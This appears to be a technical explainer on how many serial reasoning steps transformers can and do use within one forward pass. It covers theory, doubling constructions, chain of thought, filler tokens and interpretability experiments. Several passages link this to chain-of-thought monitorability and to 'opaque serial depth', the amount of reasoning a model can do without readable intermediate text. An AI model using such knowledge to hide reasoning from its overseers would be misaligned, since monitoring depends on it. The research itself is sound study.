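# How much serial depth transformers use in multi-step reasoning

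## Layers, tokens and serial steps in a transformer

A transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all large language models. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, in what is called a *forward pass*. Because the layers run one after another, the number of layers limits how many dependent reasoning steps a model can take before it outputs a token. Trained models may use far fewer steps than this limit allows. Layers also do work in parallel, retrieve memorised answers and adjust the probabilities of the next token, and how much of the stack is used for chained reasoning is an open question.

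*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". One way to complete it is to look up who performed "Imagine" (John Lennon) and then look up Lennon's spouse (Yoko Ono). Each lookup is a *hop*. Lennon, whom the prompt never names, is the *bridge entity* that links the hops.

The network cannot look up the spouse until some part of it has produced Lennon. The lookup is therefore a *serial step*, a computation that has to wait for the result of an earlier one. Many other computations can run in parallel. For example, different parts of the network can register at the same time that "Imagine" is a song, that the prompt asks for a spouse and that the next word is probably a name.

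### What a layer computes

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out one layer of a pre-normalisation transformer, the design of the Llama and Qwen models they study, in four lines:

$$a_l = \mathrm{SelfAttention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

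Here $h_l$ holds one vector for each token position. The initial vectors, $h_0$, are the token embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model learned for each vocabulary entry. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and "pre-normalisation" means applying Norm to the input of each sublayer, so the vectors in $h_l$ pass from layer to layer unscaled. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises $h_L$ and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

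The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. Both sublayers only ever add to it, so the final state is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. So layer 70 can read something that layer 5 wrote even if the layers in between did nothing with it. A computation in a late layer may therefore depend on very little of what the earlier layers computed.

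Attention is the part that moves information between positions. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, each attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ at every position by multiplying the vector there by learned matrices. It then compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

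$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}$$

The weights $A_{t,t'}$ add up to one across the earlier positions, $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the dimension of the head's vectors, and $\Delta h_t$ is what the head adds to the stream at position $t$. A layer runs many heads in parallel and sums their outputs. In the example, a head at the last word, "is", can read information from the position of "Imagine".

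The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Barez and colleagues say that, roughly, attention routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. On that account, the step from "Imagine" to Lennon would happen mostly in an MLP, and attention would carry the result to the position where the model uses it.

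### Up the stack, and back down through text

According to the equations, the vector at layer $l+1$ and position $t$ depends only on vectors at layer $l$, at position $t$ or earlier. Suppose a model with 80 layers identifies Lennon in layer 30. It then has to look up his spouse in a later layer. If the only copy of the fact about Lennon's marriage is in the MLP of layer 12, the model can't use it for this lookup, because layer 12 has already run in that forward pass. Biran and colleagues suspect that this kind of problem causes some failures on two-hop questions, since they find the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones.

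A longer prompt does not increase the number of serial steps, counted in sublayers, that a transformer can take within a forward pass. Attention can carry a result from one position to a later one, but each such move also takes the result through a sublayer, and the number of sublayers is the same for any prompt length. Extra positions let the model do more computation in parallel.

A model can bring a result back to the first layer by writing it as a token. The token joins the text, and its embedding enters the next forward pass at the first layer. If the model writes "The performer is John Lennon", the spouse lookup can use the whole stack, including layer 12. Text that a model writes on the way to its answer is called a *chain of thought* (CoT). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a transformer, the CoT is the only route by which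 information gets from later layers to earlier ones. Later positions can still read the internal vectors of earlier positions through attention, but only at layers above the one that produced them.

A generated token carries much less information than the residual stream. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that the blogger nostalgebraist examined in *interpreting GPT* (2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the choice of one token conveys at most about 16 bits. The residual stream in the version with 1.5 billion parameters has 1,600 numbers at every position. Csordás and colleagues accordingly describe chain of thought as full recurrence with "discretization between steps". The model starts again from the first layer, but it carries forward only what it has written. It can keep generating tokens, though, and each one adds another full pass through the layers.

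All this holds for ordinary transformers, but some newer designs run the same layers several times per token or feed the last layer's vector back in as input. Both pass results from later layers back to earlier ones in a form that nobody can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much hidden computation a design allows by the length of the longest serial computation it can do without an interpretable intermediate step.

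### Available, required and used depth

"Depth" can mean at least three things here, and arguments about transformers go wrong when one stands in for another.

*Available depth* is the longest chain of serial steps that the architecture permits. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with two sublayers each, so its available depth is 160 if each sublayer counts as one step. The sublayer is a coarse unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it is not obvious whether a normalisation should count as a separate layer, or whether attention should count as deeper than a linear map.

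*Required depth* is the fewest serial steps with which a model of a given width can solve a problem. Width matters because parallel work can replace serial work. For example, a machine whose basic step is to add two numbers needs seven serial steps to add eight one-digit numbers if it can do only one addition at a time. If it can do four at once, it needs three steps, because it can add the numbers in pairs, then add the four sums in pairs, then add the last two results. A machine with room for a table of all 100 million possible inputs needs only a single lookup. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such tables by limiting circuit size in their formal definition. The counts for a real transformer would differ from those in this example because attention sums over many positions at once.

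*Used depth* is the number of serial steps that a trained model takes on a given input. A model with 160 sublayers and plenty of width could still have learned to add the eight numbers with a running total. Its available depth would be 160, the required depth three and the used depth seven. Used depth depends on what the model learned in training, so it can't be determined from the architecture and the problem alone.

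For the Imagine prompt, the required depth is two if the model stores the performer and the marriage as separate facts. But the song and Yoko Ono often appear together in text, so a model may have learned to go directly from one to the other. This *shortcut* has a used depth of one and gives the same answer. It doesn't reduce the required depth of two-hop questions in general, because it works only for pairs the model has memorised.

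Used depth can also be smaller than the number of layers that affect the answer. Forty layers could each raise the score of "Yoko" a little, using the same information and not relying on each other's output. Removing any of them would change the prediction, but together they would make up only one serial step.

### The view of residual networks as many shallow paths

Researchers noticed this possibility before transformers existed. Residual networks for image recognition also add each block's output to a running vector, and Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argued that such a network is better seen as a collection of many paths than as a single deep one. Two blocks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are enough to show the idea:

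$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

If the blocks are linear, the last term splits in two:

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0))$$

There are now four paths from input to output. One skips both blocks, one goes through $f_1$ alone, one goes through $f_2$ alone, and the only path with two blocks in series goes through $f_1$ and then $f_2$.

The split is exact only for linear blocks. If $f_2$ is ReLU and its inputs are 3 and −2, applying it to their sum gives 1, but applying it to each input and adding the results gives 3 + 0 = 3. An MLP contains a nonlinearity like this, so its response to the outputs of earlier layers does not generally divide into one share per path. Elhage and colleagues expand transformers into sums of end-to-end paths, but for small models without MLPs and with normalisation set aside. Even in those models, the attention weights depend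 on the input.

With that caveat, a large model with 160 sublayers has $2^{160}$ paths, about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, because a path can go through or skip each sublayer. The number of paths that go through exactly $k$ sublayers is the binomial coefficient $\binom{160}{k}$. The mean is 80 sublayers and the standard deviation is about 6.3, so about 95% of paths go through between 68 and 92. Exactly one path goes through all 160, and fewer than one in a billion go through 40 or fewer.

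Veit and colleagues measured which paths matter, since a count of paths does not show this. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 residual modules, and they trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. More than 95% of its paths run through 19 to 35 modules. They sampled paths and measured how much gradient, the signal used to adjust a network's weights in training, reached the input along each one. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. They multiplied the gradient per path by the number of paths of each length and found that nearly all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

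To check this, they trained a new network with a random 23 of the 54 modules active in each batch, so that training used only short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

They also deleted modules from the trained network. Removing any single module made no noticeable difference, except for the few that reduce image resolution, which had a modest effect. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, removing any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. The path picture explains the difference, because deleting a module from a residual network leaves half the paths intact, while VGG has only one path. It also explains why short paths are more likely to survive. With 10 of the 54 modules deleted, about one in ten paths of length 10 remain, but only about one in 2,800 of length 27. The paper calls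 the loss of performance up to that point slight, which seems an understatement, since error was around 0.2 with 10 modules deleted. With 20 deleted, performance fell severely.

This result does not rule out serial reasoning in deep networks. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), a follow-up, accepted the ensemble description but argued that the ensemble changes during training and that the networks keep the advantage of depth. The original measurements also come from image classifiers and are averages over many images, which would hide a few inputs that need a long chain. Even the "shallow" paths of 5 to 17 modules are more than long enough for two hops, and in the linear picture a quarter of all paths go through any two given sublayers. If the result carries over to language models, it casts much more doubt on chains of fifty steps than on chains of two.

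### Tools for looking inside the stack

Finding the used depth means looking at intermediate layers, and four tools do most of that work.

nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, to show which tokens score highest there. For example, when GPT-2 processed the words "model with 175", "million" scored highest in the middle layers and a comma scored highest in the final ones. The text continued with "billion". Early layers may store information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode, so failing to find information with the lens is only weak evidence that it is absent.

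A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the identity of the bridge entity, from a layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but later layers may never use it, as Barez and colleagues stress.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of saving some activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" and pasting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the pasted activations carry information about the landmark, and the model uses that information. Patching from a working run into a corrupted one shows which activations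 are sufficient to restore an answer, and patching in the other direction shows which are necessary to keep it. Researchers usually patch one site at a time, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised cases that this can miss interactions between sites.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) pastes an internal vector into a different prompt designed to make the model put the vector's content into words. Applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method produced descriptions of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander. The layers above the paste point can add information, so a description may include more than the vector itself contains.

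## How many layers a chained problem requires in theory

Theorists can study required depth without training a model. They usually describe a problem by the Boolean circuits that solve it, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's *size* is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that with one processor per gate, the running time is proportional to the depth, however many gates there are. Depth therefore measures the serial work that remains even with unlimited parallel processors.

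### Fixed-depth transformers and the class TC⁰

A *threshold gate* takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve at a fixed depth. The depth may be 5 or 500, but it cannot change as the input length $n$ grows, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some power of $n$. Even within these limits, threshold circuits can multiply two $n$-bit numbers or add up $n$ of them.

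Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Limited precision means that, for a prompt of $n$ tokens, every internal number has on the order of $\log n$ bits, enough to store the address of any token. The proof turns each part of the transformer into a threshold circuit. Attention consists of multiplications, sums over positions and divisions, all of which fixed-depth threshold circuits can do, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. The tradeoff is that the parallel design that lets developers train transformers at massive scale also keeps their computation shallow.

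This theorem does not depend on a conjecture. But proving that the transformers it covers can't solve a particular task also requires proof that the task lies outside TC⁰, which is only conjectured for most interesting tasks. The table below has four examples. Merrill and Sabharwal discuss satisfiability and linear equations, *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the assumption behind graph connectivity, and Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) cover permutations in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*.

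| Task out of reach for fixed-depth transformers on long inputs | Conjecture behind the claim |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Solving a system of linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph | TC⁰ does not contain L |
| Tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |

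P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with only a logarithmic amount of memory. NC¹ contains the problems that logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates can solve. NC¹ lies inside L, L inside P and P inside NP, so a proof of the last conjecture in the table would settle the other three.

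A few limits hold without any conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰ if their numbers have a constant number of bits and they round after every addition. AC⁰ is TC⁰ without threshold gates, and its circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. For logarithmic precision, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the TC⁰ bound to circuits that a very fast program can construct. An older theorem, which Merrill and Sabharwal cite, puts the permanent of a matrix (the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus) outside that narrower class. The two results imply that no fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can compute the permanent exactly for matrices of every size.

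The theorems concern inputs that grow without bound while the depth stays fixed, so they don't establish a limit on how many steps an 80-layer model can chain. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers might easily solve the same problems when $n$ is small. Finding the number of layers needed for a chain of a given length takes explicit constructions, some of which use surprisingly few layers.

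### Eight lookups in three rounds

Suppose a table maps each number from 0 to 9 to another number, and the task is to find the number reached after following the table for 8 steps from 0. The direct method takes 8 lookups: 0 → 3 → 8 → 6 → 1 → 7 → 2 → 5 → 9. Each lookup needs the result of the previous one, so the required depth seems to be 8.

Repeated doubling gets there in three rounds. Only the row for $f$ comes with the question:

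| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| $f^2(x)$ | 8 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| $f^4(x)$ | 1 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| $f^8(x)$ | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Each round applies the latest row to itself:

$$f^{2m}(x) = f^m\big(f^m(x)\big)$$

For example, $f$ sends 0 to 3 and 3 to 8, so $f^2$ sends 0 to 8. Then $f^2$ sends 8 to 1, so $f^4$ sends 0 to 1. Finally, $f^4$ sends 1 to 9, so $f^8$ sends 0 to 9, the same result as the direct way.

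Doubling takes 30 lookups instead of 8, and most of them are for starting points other than the one in the question. But the 10 lookups in each round don't depend on each other, so a machine that can do 10 at once needs only 3 serial steps. A chain of 1,024 steps would take 10 rounds. Counting the steps in the obvious solution can therefore greatly overstate the required depth.

Attention suits this procedure because every position can do a lookup in every layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, analyzed this for a task they call $k$-hop induction heads. The input is a string such as "baebcabebdea". One hop goes from a letter back to its previous occurrence, then one place to the right. From the final "a", the first hop lands on the "b" after the previous "a". The second hop goes from that "b" back to the previous "b" and lands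 on the "c" after it.

They constructed a transformer that does $k$ hops with this many layers:

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

The transformer has one attention head per layer, and its vectors have a constant number of entries. Once every position has a pointer to the place where its hop lands, it can attend to that place and copy the pointer stored there, which doubles the number of hops the pointer covers. A single hop takes two layers, and each doubling adds one, so eight hops take five. All the pointers lead backwards, so this works even though a language model's attention can't look ahead. The formula assumes that an MLP can compute any function of the vector at its position. It counts only the rounds in which information has to move between positions, and a real network might need more layers for the work in between.

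Sanford and colleagues also argue that a much shallower model of modest width cannot do the task when $k$ grows as a power of the input length. This lower bound depends on the conjecture that networks of computers with limited memory need on the order of $\log N$ rounds of communication to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$. Recurrent networks, which read tokens one after another and carry a fixed-size memory, do much worse, needing at least $k$ layers or a width that grows roughly in proportion to $N/k^6$. Small transformers can learn the doubling procedure from examples.

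The steps of a chain can also differ from one another. An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads a sequence of symbols. Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can work out the state after $T$ symbols in a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. Their construction treats each symbol as a function from states to states and composes neighbouring functions. For eight symbols, this gives four functions that each cover a pair, then two that each cover four symbols, then one for the whole sequence. The model can do this before it uses the starting state. But each vector must hold a whole function, so the width grows with the number of states.

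Many automata need even fewer layers. For example, one layer can track a light switch that each symbol either flips or leaves alone, if precision grows with the length of the sequence. Attention adds up the flips, and the MLP checks whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that a depth independent of $T$ suffices for every "solvable" automaton, a technical condition that fails when, for example, the symbols can rearrange five objects in every possible way. That depth still grows slightly faster than the square of the number of states, and the width can grow much faster than that. For automata that are not solvable, no fixed depth is enough unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

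Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because their depth grows more slowly than the number of steps. These shortcuts are correct for every input of the given length, unlike a memorised link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give explicit layer counts for log-depth solutions. Their construction recognises any regular language, meaning any set of strings that an automaton can pick out, with $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers for strings of length $n$. By this formula a 32-layer model can handle 64 symbols and an 80-layer model 262,144. (The paper's introduction has 107 and 440,000, but those figures skip the rounding up.)

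Transformers need $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers to solve graph connectivity on $n$ vertices. The method again doubles the path length covered at each step. If there is a path of at most four edges from A to B and another from B to C, then there is a path of at most eight from A to C. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 128 vertices and 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion, which the paper calls "practically unbounded". That seems too generous, because the construction also uses $n^3$ extra token positions, one for every triple of vertices, and in practice the model would run out of positions long before it ran out of layers. The 128-vertex graph already takes about 2.1 million of them, and the largest one would take about $10^{28}$. Some of the attention heads also have to attend to later positions.

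### Compositions that need almost one layer per step

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved a limit on a single layer's ability to compose two functions. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, later found a task that a small standard transformer cannot do with only logarithmic depth. Their proof does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

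In their task, the prompt lists the functions in reverse, with the last one to apply at the front, and the query comes at the end. All but the first function also take an extra argument:

$$i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell)$$

Here $z_{\ell+1}$ is the function, $i_\ell$ is the result so far, and $w_\ell$ is the extra argument, which is part of the query. Since a language model attends only to earlier tokens, the positions that hold the functions can't attend to any of the $w_\ell$. Combining two functions there in advance, as doubling does, would require accounting for every value the missing argument might take.

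Chen and colleagues proved that $L$ layers cannot compose $L$ functions in this way if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, $d$ the dimension of each head and $p$ the number of bits of precision. With $L+1$ layers, a very small model can do it. So can a model with on the order of $\log L$ layers if its attention can look in both directions, because the positions with the functions can then see the query. The same chain thus has a very different required depth depending on whether attention can look ahead.

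The exponent in this bound is so small that the bound barely constrains models of realistic size. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. If a two-layer model has $Hdp = 10{,}000$, slightly less than the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least $10^{1024}$ tokens. The theorem does establish unconditionally how the requirements grow, which is rare in this field. It remains open whether an actual 80-layer model could manage 80 or 800 such compositions in a prompt of ordinary length.

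### A table in the prompt and facts in the weights

Doubling requires space to store the intermediate tables. If the original table is in the prompt, each entry has its own token position, and the vector there can hold $f(x)$, then $f^2(x)$, then $f^4(x)$. Each layer updates all the entries at once.

Facts such as who performed "Imagine" are usually stored in the model's weights, which don't change during a forward pass. The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" mentions one song, so the model can look up one performer. To use doubling, it would have to work out the performer's spouse for every song it knows and keep the results in its activations, even though the prompt has no token positions for the other songs. A chain of $k$ such facts should therefore take about $k$ serial lookups, unless the model has memorised some of the combinations. This is an inference from how doubling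 works, not a theorem.

Small sets of entities are an exception, which suggests that the obstacle is the size of the table more than the fact that it is stored in the weights. With 500 entities, a relation such as "teacher of" is a list of 500 answers of 9 bits each, or 4,500 bits. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers at each position, which hold 25,600 bits at 16-bit precision. In principle, the model could load a whole relation into one vector and combine relations in pairs, as in the construction for automata. With a million entities, the list takes 20 million bits, which is too many to fit in the vector.

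The number of combinations to memorise also grows rapidly with the number of hops. One dataset in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) has 20 relations, so each starting person has 400 two-hop questions and 160,000 four-hop ones.

The same paper has the theorem that comes closest to the inference above. It concerns questions of the form "Who is the $r_k$ of the … of the $r_1$ of $e$?", where $e$ is a person and the model has the facts in its weights. Yao and colleagues proved that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers must satisfy

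$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

where $d$ is now the width of the whole residual stream. The relations come before the person's name, so the model has to process them without knowing whom the question is about. The last few tokens can then receive at most $4LpdH$ bits about the relations. In the worst case, $k$ relations can combine into at least $1.5^k$ different functions, and it takes more than $k/2$ bits to specify one of them. The inequality follows.

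The bound's linear growth in $k$ only weakly supports the idea that the model does one lookup after another, because the bound comes from how much information can reach the final tokens and does not depend on the order of the lookups. The proof also assumes that where the model attends does not depend on $e$, and Yao and colleagues leave open whether it needs this assumption. The constant is so small that, with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and 16-bit numbers, the bound does not require a second layer until about 1.2 million hops.

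A separate argument from complexity theory needs no assumption about attention. If there are five entities and the relations can generate all their even permutations, the number of layers must grow with $k$, provided that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The argument doesn't establish how fast it must grow.

### What written reasoning and filler tokens add

Writing out intermediate results removes the limit on serial steps. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with $T$ gates can. Each token is the value of one gate. To produce the next token, attention fetches the gate's two inputs from anywhere in the text, and an MLP applies the gate. Li and colleagues describe writing a result down as resetting its depth to 0. With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve every problem in P.

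The gain over answering at once is proven for constant precision, but for logarithmic precision it depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits. The construction also stores the circuit in the position encodings and uses a different circuit for each input length. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

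In this theory, a chain of thought of about $\log n$ tokens adds little to a fixed-depth transformer. The model can still solve only problems in TC⁰, because there are only polynomially many texts of that length, and a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. By contrast, Merrill and Sabharwal show that about $\log n$ additional layers are enough for graph connectivity, which is probably outside TC⁰, so layers and tokens are not interchangeable one for one.

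The $k$-hop task shows the same gap on a smaller scale. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least $k$ tokens to solve it, unless the transformer is very wide, and that a number of tokens proportional to $k$ is enough. A model that writes no tokens needs five layers for eight hops. In Chen and colleagues' task, a one-layer model can compose $L$ functions by writing $L$ steps.

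Filler tokens, which theorists also call padding or pause tokens, have no relevant content but give the model more positions to compute at. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Earlier work had shown only that they can't solve problems outside TC⁰. The proof uses a logic that can describe every problem in TC⁰. For a formula with $k$ variables and an input of length $n$, the construction uses $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning input positions to the variables, and evaluates one level of the formula per layer.

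*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proved that filler tokens let constant-depth transformers solve problems that they otherwise could not. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the limit on what transformers with filler tokens can solve is AC⁰ for constant precision and TC⁰ for precision that grows with the input. This limit barely depends on the type of attention or the width of the model.

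Solving problems outside TC⁰ takes more depth, more written tokens, or both. A looped transformer adds depth by reusing its layers. With on the order of $(\log n)^d$ loops and enough filler tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, the class for threshold circuits whose depth grows as $(\log n)^d$. *Looped Transformers* (2026) attributes the added workspace to the filler tokens and the added sequential depth to the loops.

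Filler tokens can't raise the limit that the number of layers sets on serial steps in a forward pass, but they may reduce the number of layers a chained problem requires. In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that attends only to earlier positions can imitate one of the same depth that attends in both directions, if the number of filler tokens equals the number of layers times the input length. The filler tokens come after the whole prompt, so they can attend to all of it.

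This suggests that a model with filler tokens could solve Chen and colleagues' composition task with on the order of $\log L$ layers instead of $L+1$. For 64 functions, that would be a constant multiple of 6 layers instead of 65. This is an inference from two papers that idealise attention somewhat differently, and it appears in neither.

When the facts are stored in the weights, filler tokens would have to help in another way. A model could use the extra positions to look up the spouses of several likely performers while it is still identifying the right performer. It would then just have to select the matching spouse, but this works only if the right performer is among the candidates.

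## Procedures that small transformers learn for chained tasks

To see which procedures transformers learn, researchers train small ones on a single artificial task. The researchers control the length of the chain in each question and can examine the trained network's internal computations.

### Climbing a tree one edge per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in binary trees. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, then gives a goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. The network must write the path from the root to the goal. At the root it has to pick a branch before writing anything, so the search has to fit into one forward pass. The network got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

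The network works backwards through the tree from the goal. Each edge in the prompt is two tokens, the parent and then the child. In layer 1, attention copies every parent to the position of its child, and it copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. In each later layer, the head at the last position finds the edge that leads to the current node and copies the parent. Suppose the tree contains the edges A→B, B→C and C→G, and G is the goal. Layer 2 finds C, layer 3 finds B and layer 4 finds A. Since layer 1 only prepares the edges, a six-layer network can climb up to five of them this way.

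If this account is right, the output of the head in layer 4 should depend only on which node lies three edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers but not the last two.

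The network handles longer paths by running the same climb at several positions at once. Tokens whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, each store a short stretch of path from a different starting node. If the last position holds B→C→G and a comma holds A→E→B, a late layer can join them and move from B to A in one step. Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote these extra positions after layer 4 with activations from another tree. This made no difference for paths of up to four edges, very little for five, and a large one for longer paths.

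The last two layers also use a heuristic that raises the scores of the current node's children, except for leaves, which are usually dead ends. This improves the network's guesses when it can't trace the whole path. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the training prompts were shuffled.

### Merging paths at every node

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers to search directed graphs without cycles. Given the edges, a start and a goal, the network has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. The difficulty of a question is its *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. The main network had six layers with one head each, and its tokens could attend in both directions. It trained on 883 million graphs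 of up to 41 vertices, with lookaheads of up to 20, so following one edge per layer would not have been enough.

The position for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from that vertex. In every layer, attention copies in the set of a vertex on the boundary of the current set, and the position keeps the union of the two. If vertex 1 reaches vertex 3 and vertex 3 reaches vertex 5, the next layer records that vertex 1 reaches vertex 5. The sets can double in size with each layer, as in the doubling procedure from the theory. The network does this for all vertices at once, including those irrelevant to the question.

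To test this account, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and kept those that mattered for the answer. They then perturbed the input to see which tokens and positions each of these attention operations depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried all of the path's vertices to the final output. Almost all examples met this criterion in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may also use other procedures, because the method discards operations that don't fit the pattern.

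The networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. One that was trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also solved 13 and 14 but nothing longer, although five full doublings would cover 32 steps. It had learned the parallel procedure but used more depth than the task required. Saparov and colleagues attribute this to the network having more layers than it needed, which let it solve the training examples without learning the largest merges.

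With eight layers and a fixed width, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks did not clearly need less training. A lack of depth is unlikely to explain the failures because, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), attention can triple its reach in each layer. But the choice of training graphs mattered a great deal. In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and a network trained on them did poorly even at lookaheads of about five, which it had occasionally seen in training.

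### Grouping a sequence of rearrangements

Merging also appears when the chain is a sequence. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 12 layers.

The researchers first worked out how many positions each procedure would get right at each layer. A model that applied one rearrangement per layer would have the correct order for only about the first 12 positions by its last layer. A model that grouped neighbouring rearrangements, as in Liu and colleagues' construction, would double the number of positions covered with each layer and could finish 100 in seven layers. In tests with linear probes, the share of correct positions rose roughly exponentially with depth, which fits grouping.

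Activation patching led to the same conclusion. Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement, which changes the final order, and then restored the original activations for the first $t$ positions at one layer. In a model that groups rearrangements, the first one becomes part of larger groups at each layer, and their results are stored further to the right. The shortest stretch of restored positions that recovers the original final order should therefore double in length with each layer, and this is what they found.

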